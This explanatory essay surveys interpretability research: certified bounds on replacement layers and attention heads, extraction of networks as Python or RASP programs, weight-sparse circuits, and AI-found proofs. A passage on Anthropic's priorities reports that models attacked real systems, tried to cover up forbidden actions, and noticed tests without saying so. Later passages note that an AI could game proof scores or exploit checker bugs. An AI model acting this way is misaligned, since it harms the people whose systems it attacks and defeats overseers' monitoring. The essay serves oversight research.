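Larger replacement layers can be verified, but it is harder to learn anything from them. Llama 3.2's sparse autoencoder keeps the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features and sets the rest to zero. For complete rephrasings, the verifier couldn't determine whether 131,037 of the features would be kept or dropped. It could still bound the error in an early layer at about 1.9 for a typical sentence, but it could determine almost nothing about which concepts were active.

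Each of these certificates covers only one layer. The box at each layer comes from activations the researchers observed, and nothing proves that the earlier layers always produce activations inside it. To certify a whole model, a verifier would have to show that everything one block can output fits in the next block's box. The researchers estimate that the boxes for GPT-2's middle layer are about five times too small for this. They suggest making the boxes larger, using more computation or retraining parts of the model.

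### Where an attention head looks when the input shifts

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, also published in September, certified attention heads instead. They asked whether a head that attends mainly to a certain word in one sentence would keep doing so after a small change to the activations that represent the sentence.

Their method uses the fact that a head's shares of attention add up to one. Suppose the verifier has shown that a head gives one word between 0.5 and 0.7 of its attention, another between 0.2 and 0.5, and a third between 0.1 and 0.3. The ranges alone would allow the first two words to tie at 0.5, but the third word gets at least 0.1, so if the first gets 0.5, the second gets at most 0.4. The first word therefore always gets the most attention. The method also tracks exactly how the activations of two words combine in an attention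 score, whereas simpler verifiers treat them as varying independently.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to two heads in the first layer of GPT-2. Both belong to the published circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John, where they detect that a name has appeared before. For one head, the researchers certified on all 60 test sentences that a very small perturbation could not change the word it attended to most. For the other, they could certify this on only one sentence. Even without a perturbation, the second head showed the expected pattern in only 36 of the 60 sentences, while the first showed it in all 60, so ordinary inspection would have given some warning. With a perturbation four times as large, they could not certify either head on any sentence.

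The table shows how often the method could certify a head's main target in different models. The true rate should lie between the certified rate and the rate at which targets survived every attack.

| Part of the model | Size of perturbation | Certified | Certified with simple boxes | Survived every attack | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 3.8% | 95.0% | 0.7 seconds |
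| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 52.3% | 72.7% | 5 seconds |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 26.9% | 78.1% | 22 seconds |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 10.7% | 90.9% | 45 minutes |

The method does much better than simple boxes, but the gap between it and the attacks widens as the models get larger. GPT-2 medium has only 355 million weights, and the tests on GPT-2's second layer used eight-token inputs.

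Two other limits matter more. The perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance from a token to its nearest neighbour, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word with another. The results beyond the first layer also aren't fully proved. The method approximates the earlier layers with a linear formula, estimates the formula's error from samples, and multiplies that estimate by 1.5 or 2 for safety. A proven bound on this error exists, but it is much looser. The researchers searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none, which is good evidence but not a proof.

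On 45 of 50 inputs, GPT-2's predicted next token kept its lead over the other 19 most likely tokens throughout the region. It kept its lead over the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens on 20 of the 50 inputs. These results also depend on sampled estimates.

The certificates can still help with smaller decisions. In a toy model with 1,218 weights and two heads in each layer, deleting either head did not change ordinary accuracy. The standard method, which measures how sensitive the model is to each head, would often have removed the one that tracked the input. Choosing with the certificates gave an average accuracy under attack of 84.5% over 20 training runs, compared with 78.5% for the standard method.

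### How much circuit tracing and replacement layers capture

Most explanations of language models come with no guarantee, so we can only judge them by how often they seem to work and how much they leave out. In *circuit tracing*, researchers swap a model's MLP layers for replacement layers and draw an attribution graph of the features that led to a particular output. Anthropic applied this to one of its deployed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

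When Anthropic's researchers replaced all of a model's MLP layers at once with replacement layers, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original in roughly half of cases. To study a particular prompt, they correct the replacement by adding back its error at each step. The corrected version gives exactly the original model's output, but the corrections are unexplained and hold only for that prompt. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that correcting each input separately partly defeats the purpose of finding the mechanism that the model uses on all inputs.

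A common measure can make a replacement layer look better than it is, because it compares the replacement with deleting the layer. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 12.0 when researchers delete a layer, and is 2.5 with the replacement. The replacement avoids 95% of the increase in loss, but a model with a loss of 2.5 may be far worse at predicting text than one with a loss of 2.0.

Bushnaq therefore proposed estimating how much computation it would take to train a model that performed equally badly. By this standard, inserting a single sparse autoencoder into a language model in 2024 usually wasted more than 90% of the training computation, and sometimes more than 99%. Inserting several, as circuit tracing requires, could waste even more. Gao agreed with the measure, while the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda pointed out that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss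 into computation.

The newer figures mentioned earlier, 10% for OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder and 12% for the decomposition of a small model, are not much better, though the decomposition covers every layer at once. Deleting a model's weakest neuron activations can do less damage, but someone still has to explain the neurons that remain.

There are also doubts about what the features mean. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a 2026 result that sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights score about as well on interpretability as ones trained on real models. Another result is that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. So a feature with a convincing label may reflect the data or the autoencoder more than the model.

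### Can anyone compress a language model into an explanation?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone can reduce a large model, which can take up a terabyte, to something a person could grasp. They compare language models to other complex systems, such as brains and the weather, which scientists often understand better through large-scale patterns than by tracing every small part. They would rather researchers start from how a model represents whole concepts and work down from there.

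Much of the apparent complexity of language models might come from poor tools and fixable design flaws, if they resemble the image-recognition network in Cammarata's essay. The last layer of that network, an early one called InceptionV1, had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and no change in size, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used coarser concepts rather than combining unrelated ones in the same neuron. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

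But even when neurons are readable, an explanation that covers all of them is long. Qwen3-32B, the model used for Cammarata's 90% estimate, has about 1.6 million neurons in its MLP layers. Describing each in ten words would take about 16 million words, without covering how they interact.

Other researchers were divided about the essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict the 90% figure, because it's much easier to say what a neuron responds to than to explain how the network computes and uses that response.

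The choice of test data also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work on neurons but pointed out that one of the original aims was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. A neuron's description might be accurate on ordinary text but miss those cases. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the results apply to the unpublished architectures those laboratories use.

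Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection concerns what a person can grasp, so it doesn't rule out a long proof that only a machine can check. Someone who wanted only guarantees could accept most of their argument. But such proofs don't exist for language models yet, and Gross doesn't expect compact ones for deployed models without retraining. The certificates fit this prediction fairly well. The bounds for GPT-2's autoencoder became much tighter only after retraining, which changed the imitation but left the model itself as fragile as before.

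### Why Anthropic stopped aiming for a complete explanation first

Two of the largest industrial interpretability teams have moved away from complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, with experiments to measure progress. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team now gave priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

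Part of the reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and part is urgency. Companies monitor their models largely by reading what they write, including their reasoning, and that writing is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found a similar decline in how informative GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is. Anthropic's models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate such incidents, the team needs to know what a model was representing internally when it acted, and it can't wait for a full theory of the model.

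The team has found it easier to translate a model's activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which trains two copies of the model. One learns to turn a list of activations into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

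In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention it. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. This was necessary because the training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the two copies could in principle end up sharing a misleading code.

Lindsey says that Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitoring its deployed models, though they aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A description from such a tool might show that a model represents its input as a likely test. Unlike a compact proof, though, it wouldn't explain how the weights produced that representation or put a limit on how it could affect the model's behaviour.

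## Rewriting the network as readable code

Much of the difficulty in proving anything about a network comes from small errors that an explanation omits but a proof has to bound. Extracting the network's algorithm and running it as ordinary code can discard these errors. If an activation is 0.97 on some inputs and 1.02 on others, the program stores 1 for all of them, and no later step has to allow for the difference.

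The proof then covers only the program, so it doesn't help anyone who has already deployed the network. The program may also do the job worse than the network if the cases where they differ include rare facts and exceptions that a tidy program leaves out.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect rewriting a network as code to reduce its performance, because they think networks are better than ordinary code at learning an algorithm but not at running it. A network's outputs change smoothly with its weights, so training can keep moving the weights in whatever direction reduces the error, while a search through Python programs has no such direction to follow. They suggest that a network could write code for what it has learned, as a physicist writes down a law of motion, or that a second AI system could study the network's weights and extract the algorithm.

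### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction for small recurrent networks. Tegmark is one of the authors. If x is the next item in the list, h the stored activations and y the output, each step of such a network is

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

1. It trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest that makes no mistakes on a test batch.
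2. It simplifies the weights. Many different settings of the weights give exactly the same outputs, so MIPS picks one in which the stored activations affect each other as little as possible. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It converts the stored activations into bits or whole numbers. For example, if an activation only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
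4. It searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce f and g, and inserts them into a Python loop.

Without the simplification, the program extracted from a network that adds up the last five numbers contains lines such as "next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480". The simplified program stores the last five numbers and adds them.

When MIPS ran this process on a network that adds binary numbers, the stored activations formed four tight clusters, enough for two bits. There are 24 ways to label four clusters with two bits, and MIPS tries them all and keeps the labels that give the shortest program. (With four bits there would be 16 clusters and about 20 trillion ways.) One bit turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the other the carry. The program adds the two input digits and the old carry, outputs 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is more than 1. For 6 + 3, or 0110 + 0011,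 it works from right to left:

| Input digits | Old carry | Total | Output | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1001, which is 9.

This works for numbers of any length because the total at every step equals the output plus twice the new carry, so no part of the sum is lost. This one-line argument replaces a trace that doubles in length with every extra digit in either number.

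Michaud and colleagues translated the program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it adds any two 10-digit binary numbers correctly. They had to write the supporting statements by hand. There are only about a million pairs of such numbers, so running the program on all of them would have proved the same thing. The proof also doesn't cover the network, which MIPS had tested on a batch of 65,536 examples, or at most about 6% of the pairs.

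MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 from a few examples, but it failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The researchers had already excluded any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so MIPS failed on the other 30 because it couldn't extract a correct program from the network.

They identify two main causes. Sometimes noisy activations make a few entries in the table for f or g wrong, so no simple formula fits exactly, although a person could still see the pattern. In other cases the network stores a continuous quantity, as it does when finding the most common of several digits, and the activations don't correspond to bits or whole numbers.

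These failures don't show that short programs are missing. MIPS extracted addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8, even though the algorithms for each task differ only in the base or modulus.

### Extracting programs from transformers

Extraction is harder for transformers because their features overlap in the same activations. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by designing a transformer in which each attention head copies one number from one position and each small MLP reads only two numbers. Training gradually forces each component from a blend of several options to a single one. A program then checks whether each head copies from a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest number nearby, and searches for a formula that matches each MLP. When the task is to tell whether exactly one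 of two bits x and y is 1, the extracted code simplifies to x + y − 2xy.

The method did about as well as MIPS on the tasks both were tested on, and it handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. But its program for dividing binary numbers by three was right only 67% of the time, and its program for motion in a magnetic field only 2%. The restrictions that make this transformer readable also limit what it can compute, and for some tasks it may need more layers as the input gets longer.

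In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small transformers with an ordinary design into RASP, a family of programming languages whose instructions mirror the parts of a transformer. They prove that a transformer can be translated exactly into their version of RASP if a linear operation can replace its layer normalization. The resulting program needs variables for every path through the network, so its length grows exponentially with depth. For models that find the most frequent character in a string, the program had 56 lines with one layer and 16,201,616 with four.

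A second program then deletes anything that doesn't seem to affect the output and replaces tables of weights with simple rules where it can. Both translations shrank to the same kind of three-line program, which gives every character equal attention. For example, "babc" becomes 25% a, 50% b and 25% c, and the character with the largest share gets the highest score.

The long program matches the model exactly but is unreadable, and shortening it enough to read may lose that exact match. Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of sampled inputs. To prove that the short program captures how the model works, they would have to bound the effect of everything they deleted.

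The models were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. Extraction worked for all eight algorithmic tasks where a model did well on the longer inputs, and for 9 of 14 tasks that involved recognizing strings with a certain structure. It failed for every task where no model did well on the longer inputs. A model that has learned a general rule seems much more likely to contain a short program than one that relies on shortcuts.

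Verifying such a program may be feasible. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues adapted existing verification software to a related language, C-RASP, though they learned their programs from examples rather than from a network's weights. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted part of their own language can express exactly the same functions as C-RASP, so it might be possible to combine the two methods.

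### Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made transformers easier to read by removing most of the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

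The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit's main components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so this task uses fewer than a quarter of them.

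Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and chooses two if the average is high enough. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

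Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The researchers haven't scaled them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect such models ever to match the best ordinary ones. Interpreting each of three circuits also took a researcher about a day.

Researchers have begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with small translators that convert the activations of one into those of the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, which made the ordinary model much more likely to output the other type. This suggests that the two models represent quotation marks in related ways, but it doesn't show that they compute the same thing.

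A circuit for one task also doesn't fully explain its weights, because a weight can have a different function in other circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of non-zero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

### Proving that a circuit matches a program

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tested whether circuits agree with short programs. The tests used a *solver*, which is software that either proves a statement or finds a counterexample. Some tests were on OpenAI's sparse circuits, which were hard to give to the solver directly, so Somani trained a small network to imitate each circuit and compared the program with the imitation.

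| What the solver compared with a program | Task | Inputs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit in a transformer with about 8,000 weights | Closing quotes | 128 | Equal |
| Circuit in the same transformer | Choosing a bracket type | 128 | Equal |
| Imitation of an OpenAI circuit | Tracking quotes | A limited set of simplified inputs | Counterexample |
| Imitation of an OpenAI circuit | Counting brackets | A limited set of simplified inputs | Equal |
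| Circuit in a rebuilt model the size of GPT-2 | Closing quotes | 1,280 | Equal |

In the case with a counterexample, the program had matched the circuit on every example in the original dataset. But the solver found that after `!"!`, the circuit outputs a single quote and the program outputs a double quote. The double quote seems to be correct, so the program is a better description of the task than of the circuit.

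The GPT-2-sized case required the most changes. Somani first searched for circuits in the usual way. One circuit for choosing brackets was right on every prompt used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A later version was right on 255 of 256. The only version that was right on every new prompt (512 of 512) included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

Somani concluded that "we must build the object we can verify". The model already used simpler replacements for softmax and the usual nonlinearity. Somani removed its layer normalization, which hardly affected its predictions, then replaced two attention heads with short programs and retrained only the weights that carry information through them. The final circuit has three connections and needs only one of these programs. The solver checked it on all 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds.

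Running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts would have shown that it agrees with the program. The solver also proved that changing each of the circuit's final activations by up to 0.01 can't change the answer. Both results concern only which of two quotation marks gets the higher score. Somani also reports a counterexample outside those prompts.

The proof also doesn't cover everything the model does on this task. With both heads deleted, the original model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly, so other parts of it can do nearly the same job. Somani measured this backup but didn't verify it.

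### Do language and vision have short programs?

In 2025 Tegmark conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted as code grows with the network's intelligence. Cats can't write code, and people can put a modest part of what they know into programs. Tegmark expects systems close to superintelligence to be very good at turning their knowledge into code.

The 2023 manifesto warned that a network might need at least human-level intelligence to turn all its knowledge into code, since humans are the only species that can do this fairly well. By then it could be too late to make the network safe. Having another AI system extract the knowledge might avoid this problem.

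The results so far don't test Tegmark's conjecture, because the networks in these experiments can't write programs about themselves. A better test would be to have increasingly capable models write code to replace themselves on a task such as translation, and measure how much of their performance the code retains.

Gross prefers to prove things about code written by an AI, which avoids extracting code from a network. The code for a critical job could be much smaller and more predictable than a network, and Gross told Filan that even a modest guarantee about code can be powerful. If a web browser provably never prints a page unless the user clicks "print", attackers can't run arbitrary code in it, since such code could print a page.

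Gross thinks people who want guarantees about a messy network should simplify it, learn how it works, and have an AI system write a new version on the same principles, rather than commit to deploying the original.

These plans may fail for tasks such as language and vision if no reasonably short program can do them well. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that learned translators and image generators outperform anything people know how to code. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be equivalent to a simple RASP program because its training data are so varied. Gao and colleagues say capable models might do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

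The extraction experiments can't settle this. MIPS failed on tasks that clearly have short programs, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that no short program exists. But nearly all the successes are on tasks for which people already knew a short program, so we can infer little from them about language.

Some evidence suggests that parts of language models work like programs. Real language models contain *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Huang and colleagues extracted essentially the same algorithm from a small model trained to copy strings. Somani also cites work by Hayes and colleagues in which short Python programs replaced a substantial fraction of the attention heads in GPT-2-family models, making the models' predictions moderately worse. Those programs approximate where the heads attend and don't explain the MLP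 layers.

In another talk, Tegmark predicted that the vast majority of a large language model's weights will store facts. Researchers could then separate a huge database from a much smaller algorithm and prove things only about the algorithm. The whole program would still be enormous, but a proof that it always retrieves the right entry wouldn't have to mention every entry. This would work well for questions like "What is the capital of France?" It is less clear that this approach would work for interpreting an ambiguous sentence, where many facts may each slightly favour one reading and the algorithm has to weigh them all.

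Vision has the additional problem that nobody has a formal definition of "this picture contains a cat", whereas addition has a definition that doesn't depend on any network. Even with a short, readable program for recognizing cats, we could prove what it does with the pixels but not that its answers are right.

Filan raised a similar doubt about Gross's plan, which was that the best system for an important job may be one that nobody can write as simple code. Filan's example was that aircraft still have pilots, apparently because takeoff and landing are hard to automate well. Gross agreed that this could happen in some high-stakes settings. People would then need AI systems that understand the messy system well enough to explain why its approach is safe, and Gross thought it might be possible to turn such explanations into proofs.

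## Who finds the proof, who checks it and who can read it

So far, people have devised the strategy behind every compact proof, usually after studying a small network for a long time. AI systems might take over this work, since they now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Whether that leads to a general compressor also depends on what people need in order to trust the proofs and learn from them.

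### Proof length as a target for an AI

Proof length and tightness make a good target for an AI that searches for explanations, because a valid proof is hard to fake. But the AI could still produce valid proofs that explain very little.

The work of finding a proof doesn't count toward its length, so an AI could search for years and include only the result. The equation 83 × 97 = 8,051 proves that 8,051 isn't prime, but it doesn't show how anyone found the factors.

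The AI might also find a shortcut that doesn't depend on how the network works. For example, it might prove that one small set of test inputs gives nearly the right accuracy for every network of a given size, which most complexity theorists expect to be true. It could then write short accuracy proofs without looking inside any network.

Scoring proofs also requires someone to decide how much accuracy a shorter proof is worth. Dividing the proven accuracy by the number of operations, for instance, would rate the toy transformer's sub-cubic proof, which guarantees at least 70% accuracy, about 12 times as highly as the cubic proof, which guarantees at least 95%. It is safer to fix a limit on length and ask for the best bound within it. People should also choose the statement to prove, because an AI that chose its own could pick an easy one.

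### What AI can prove in late 2026

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and a standard assumption in theoretical computer science was that no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted this in October with a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. The algorithm behind it was discovered by an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. An Anthropic employee had asked the model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it developed the algorithm instead, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input. The result matters for theory rather than practice, because for a million numbers the lower exponent alone saves only about 1% of the steps.

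Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in the same month, OpenAI released a proof of the generalized quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude have since proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. They posted the proof in Lean, a *proof assistant* (a programming language for writing proofs, with a built-in checker). Checking it took less than 48 hours, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news feed.

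Some researchers have begun to apply these abilities to interpretability. In a project on the funding site Manifund, planned for August to November 2026, several AI models work together to propose theorems about transformers and prove them in Lean. The first question is how many attention heads a transformer needs to represent a given logical function, such as one that checks whether an odd number of its inputs are 1. The organizers plan to release a library of verified results and the system of agents that produced them.

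The researchers think the most likely cause of failure is that the problem is too hard for current systems, which may need so much expert guidance that using them works no better than ordinary research. Results about attention heads might also fail to combine once the researchers add MLP layers.

Such theorems describe what attention heads can compute in general. They could be used in compact proofs, but they don't establish what any particular trained network does. Nobody appears to have published a compact proof that an AI found for a network people hadn't already explained. People designed the crosscoder recipe, although it is largely automatic.

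### What stronger provers might not fix

Stronger provers should at least remove most of the labour. Nearly all the work in existing proofs goes into bounding errors, and the techniques for this seem to carry over from one network to another. Gross told Filan that the techniques for the toy transformer had looked completely specific to it, but turned out to be exactly the same for modular addition and for combining rearrangements. An AI could develop a library of these techniques once and reuse it.

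This work resembles verifying ordinary software, where a proof may have thousands of cases but none takes much insight. In early 2025, Gross already considered the best language models basically good enough to write such proofs. The remaining difficulty was precision, because an almost correct proof is worthless, whereas programmers can often work around almost correct code.

A prover can find a short proof only if one exists, though. Alman and Vassilevska Williams contrast 3SUM with logic puzzles. If no three of n numbers add up to zero, there is a proof of this that takes only about n^1.5 steps to check. For a million numbers, that is roughly a billion steps, instead of a trillion without the proof. But if a logic puzzle has no solution, nobody knows of a proof that is faster to check than the best methods for solving the puzzle from scratch, and some theorists conjecture that the hardest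 puzzles have none. Deciding whether any input breaks a ReLU network is as hard as these puzzles in the worst case. Nobody knows whether trained networks are more like 3SUM in having proofs that are faster to check.

AI might also make proofs faster to check by finding better algorithms. Gross told Filan that bounding the overlaps among random feature directions without comparing every pair would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. The 3SUM result solved a related problem by finding a faster way to compute selected overlaps among many short lists of numbers. But the lists have to be very short. With a million directions, each could have only about five entries, while directions in language models have thousands. The algorithm also saves time only when it can skip most of the overlaps, and a worst-case proof needs all of them.

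As provers improve, their failures will become more informative. If a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis made no progress on ARC's recurrent network with 432 weights, we could reasonably suspect that the network has no short explanation.

### What people still have to trust

A machine-checked proof removes the need to trust its author, but people still have to trust several other things:

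- **The checker.** A bug could let a false theorem through, and an AI that optimizes for accepted proofs might find it. Running a second, independently written checker reduces this risk.
- **The specification.** The checker can't tell whether the formal statement means what people think it means. If someone accidentally defines the inputs as lists whose first number is the largest, a valid proof could cover a network that always outputs the first number.
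- **The arithmetic.** A computer that stores numbers in the usual 32-bit format calculates 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 as 0, because it has no room for the last digit of 100,000,001. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. A proof's allowance for rounding therefore has to hold whatever order the hardware uses.
- **The weights.** Companies often round a model's weights to fewer bits before deploying it, which creates a slightly different network. A digital fingerprint of the file can confirm that the deployed weights match the ones in the proof, but only if the proof is about the rounded version.

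The proofs about the toy transformer require more trust than this. Gross and colleagues wrote the general argument on paper and the computation in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and their paper doesn't include the record of the computation. Readers have to trust that the argument has no gaps, that the code calculates what the argument assumes, and that PyTorch runs it correctly. Full machine checking would replace the written argument and the computation with one formal theorem about the actual weights, including the effects of rounding. It could expose a mistake in the argument or the code, but it wouldn't tighten the bound or improve the explanation.

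Proof assistants can be extremely slow on long proofs. Gross, who wrote a doctoral thesis on this problem, told Filan that verifying a ten-line function might take from a couple of seconds to a couple of minutes, and that the time can grow exponentially with the number of lines. One verification task in the thesis would have taken over four million years. If ten lines took one minute and each further line doubled the time, a function would need only 51 lines to take about that long.

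Gross blames the software for nearly all of this. The time can depend on how many assumptions the proof assistant is tracking, or on how many gaps the author has left to fill in later, and neither should matter so much. Gross helps develop Coq, a proof assistant that is about 40 years old, and estimates that at most two performance engineers have ever worked on it, so there may be plenty of easy improvements left.

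Another solution is to prove once that a short program always computes valid bounds, and then run the program at full speed outside the proof assistant. This suits compact proofs well because they already consist of a general argument and a computation. But people then also have to trust whatever compiles and runs the program.

Anthropic used an internal model to verify the main 3SUM theorems in Lean, along with every earlier result they depend on. Proof assistants can evidently handle the reasoning in a research paper, but a proof about a large network would also require them to check billions of steps of arithmetic, which is a different kind of difficulty.

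### Choosing a statement to prove

Nobody can yet write "this model is safe" as a formal statement. Gross argued to Filan that this matters less if the proof is compact enough. Researchers could prove a weak substitute, such as that a second language model would judge the first one's outputs to be safe. A short proof would have to identify the parts of the network that lead to this verdict. Gross hopes the same parts would matter for real safety, because shorter explanations tend to hold up better in new cases.

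One difficulty is that the second model becomes part of the specification, so the proof has to cover how both models behave, including any outputs that fool the second one.

Filan objected that the argument doesn't address the hardest safety problems, which are rare inputs that lead to catastrophe and outputs that look good without being good. For rare inputs, Gross proposed proving the statement over a much larger set, such as all sequences up to a certain length, each equally likely. This set would include the dangerous inputs, but they would barely affect an average over it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, nearly all sequences of 1,000 tokens are gibberish, so a model could fail on every text that anyone has ever written and still pass on more than 99.9999% of the set. The proof would have to hold for every sequence or give far more weight to meaningful text, which someone would have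 to define.

Gross argued that a compact proof would address the problem of outputs that only look good by showing why they look good. People could read it and find either that the outputs really are good or, in Filan's example, that the model is injecting people with morphine. Because the proof is short, readers would also know they had found the main reasons.

Filan replied that a very capable model solves problems people can't, so any explanation of its outputs has to involve a lot of optimization. He said this optimization is what makes the difference between looking good and being good dangerous. Gross answered that a compact proof about such a model would require a general understanding of how optimizers work, far beyond what anyone has now. A short description of the optimizer wouldn't be enough because it doesn't shorten the trace.

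By this point, Filan thought a compact proof would be so powerful that the other problems seemed minor by comparison, and became much more pessimistic about getting one. Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted. So the argument explains why people should want compact proofs, but doesn't show that they can expect to get them. It also assumes that people could learn from reading the proofs.

### Turning a valid proof into an explanation

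Someone can follow every step of a proof without seeing why the result is true. This is especially likely with existing compact proofs, because the main idea takes up little of the proof and nearly all the rest bounds the difference between an idealized network and the real one.

Gross suggested separating these two parts, so that readers could leave the error bounds to the checker and study only the idealized network. Gross also suggested producing a range of proofs, from short ones with loose bounds to long ones with tight bounds, so that people could choose one short enough to understand. Gross expects that the main obstacle to understanding is length, and that people could learn to follow a short enough proof.

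The 3SUM result is a good example of people translating an AI's proof. In September 2026 Anthropic shared Claude's algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who worked out a simpler presentation with some help from Claude. The algorithm finds selected entries in the product of two large tables. A standard approach breaks the whole product into many small multiplications, and Claude's idea was to skip the ones that none of the selected entries need. This saves work because the selected entries share most of the multiplications they need.

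The two computer scientists explained this without the field's usual technical language and replaced one of Claude's steps with other researchers' published results. They also left out slightly faster versions that were much more complicated, accepting a weaker theorem for a clearer proof.

They then extended the algorithm to new problems, which is good evidence that they understood it. For a neural network, comparable evidence would be correctly predicting behaviour that nobody had observed, as OpenAI's researchers did using their circuit for closing brackets.

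Mathematicians have done the same for OpenAI's proof that *Landau–Siegel zeros* don't exist. These are hypothetical exceptions to the generalized Riemann hypothesis that would have greatly disrupted the expected pattern of the primes. Quanta Magazine reported on November 5 that mathematicians were posting ever simpler versions, often with help from AI. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, was trying to use more elementary methods, which shortened the proof to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who produced another version, generally asks an AI to explain the main ideas of an AI paper instead of reading it directly, then tries to fill in the details.

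Proofs about networks will probably be harder to translate. The mathematicians already knew the theory around these problems, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches. No such theory exists for the internals of a particular language model, and a proof about one might depend on thousands of separate facts instead of one central idea. Each new model would also need its own translation.

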